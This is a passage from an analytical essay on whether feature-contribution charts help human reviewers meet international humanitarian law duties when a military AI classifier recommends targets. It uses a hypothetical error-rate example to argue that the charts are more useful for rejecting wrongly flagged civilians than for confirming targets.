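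The ICRC says that relying on the output of a single decision-support system is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess information from all available sources. A reviewer who reads both the score and the chart has still consulted only one source, because the chart is the same output divided into parts.

None of the targeting rules mentions explanations. Andersin notes that the law doesn't regulate how much technical knowledge commanders must have, but argues that users who get no explanation may make an insufficiently informed decision. The ICRC wants users who challenge an output to be able to account for its built-in uncertainties, assumptions and biases. Human Rights Watch goes further in its 2026 briefing, arguing that an army cannot comply with the law if it fields a system without sufficiently understanding its behaviour.

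A contribution chart would meet only a small part of these demands. It shows which features moved the score, but not who was on the training list, how the army found them or how many civilians the classifier flags by mistake. A reliable error rate beside the score would probably help the reviewer more in making a legal judgement. The chart may be more useful after an attack. Andersin is also concerned that investigators of possible war crimes may be unable to trace a recommendation to its origins, and a saved chart would at least show them which reports to look for.

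### When a bad reason is enough

Defenders of the charts can answer much of this by pointing out that a reviewer doesn't need proof that a man is a civilian to reject him as a target, and that a faithful chart can give him grounds for doubt. If the longest bar is for frequent calls to the emergency dispatch centre, an analyst who knows the city will recognise a civil defence worker, which he could not have done from the score alone. This works better the more faithful the chart is, because a chart that showed a more convincing feature instead of the dispatch calls would give him no reason to object.

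So the chart is more useful for rejecting people as targets than for approving them. If the reason is absurd, the score is worthless in that case. A sensible reason shows only that the man resembles people on the list in a way that makes sense, which is also true of many of the 1,960. This fits the law, which resolves doubt in the civilian's favour.

Rejecting people whose charts look absurd could spare many civilians and still leave a list with many errors. Suppose that 400 of the 1,960 people flagged by mistake have a bar in their chart that an analyst would recognise as absurd, and that 20 of the 1,800 members do too. Rejecting them all would spare 400 civilians and miss 20 members. Of the 3,340 people left, 53 percent would be members, up from 48 percent. An army that treated the remaining charts as confirmation would still approve 1,560 people who were not members.

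The analyst also has to notice the absurd bar and be free to act on it. In the JAMA experiment, most clinicians did not realise that a model was biased even when its heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. If the machine built a feature itself, its bar may have no name that the analyst could recognise as absurd. A bad reason can also look sensible. If the army had listed a civil defence worker by mistake, "contact with a listed person" would still look like a good reason unless the chart let the reviewer see who the contact was.

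The analyst who recognises the dispatch calls has found a fault in the classifier that has raised the scores of 350 workers. He should also be able to report it to the engineers, who can then check who is on the training list, remove the wrong names and score everyone again. If he only clicks "reject", his colleagues will have to find the same fault in each of the other files.
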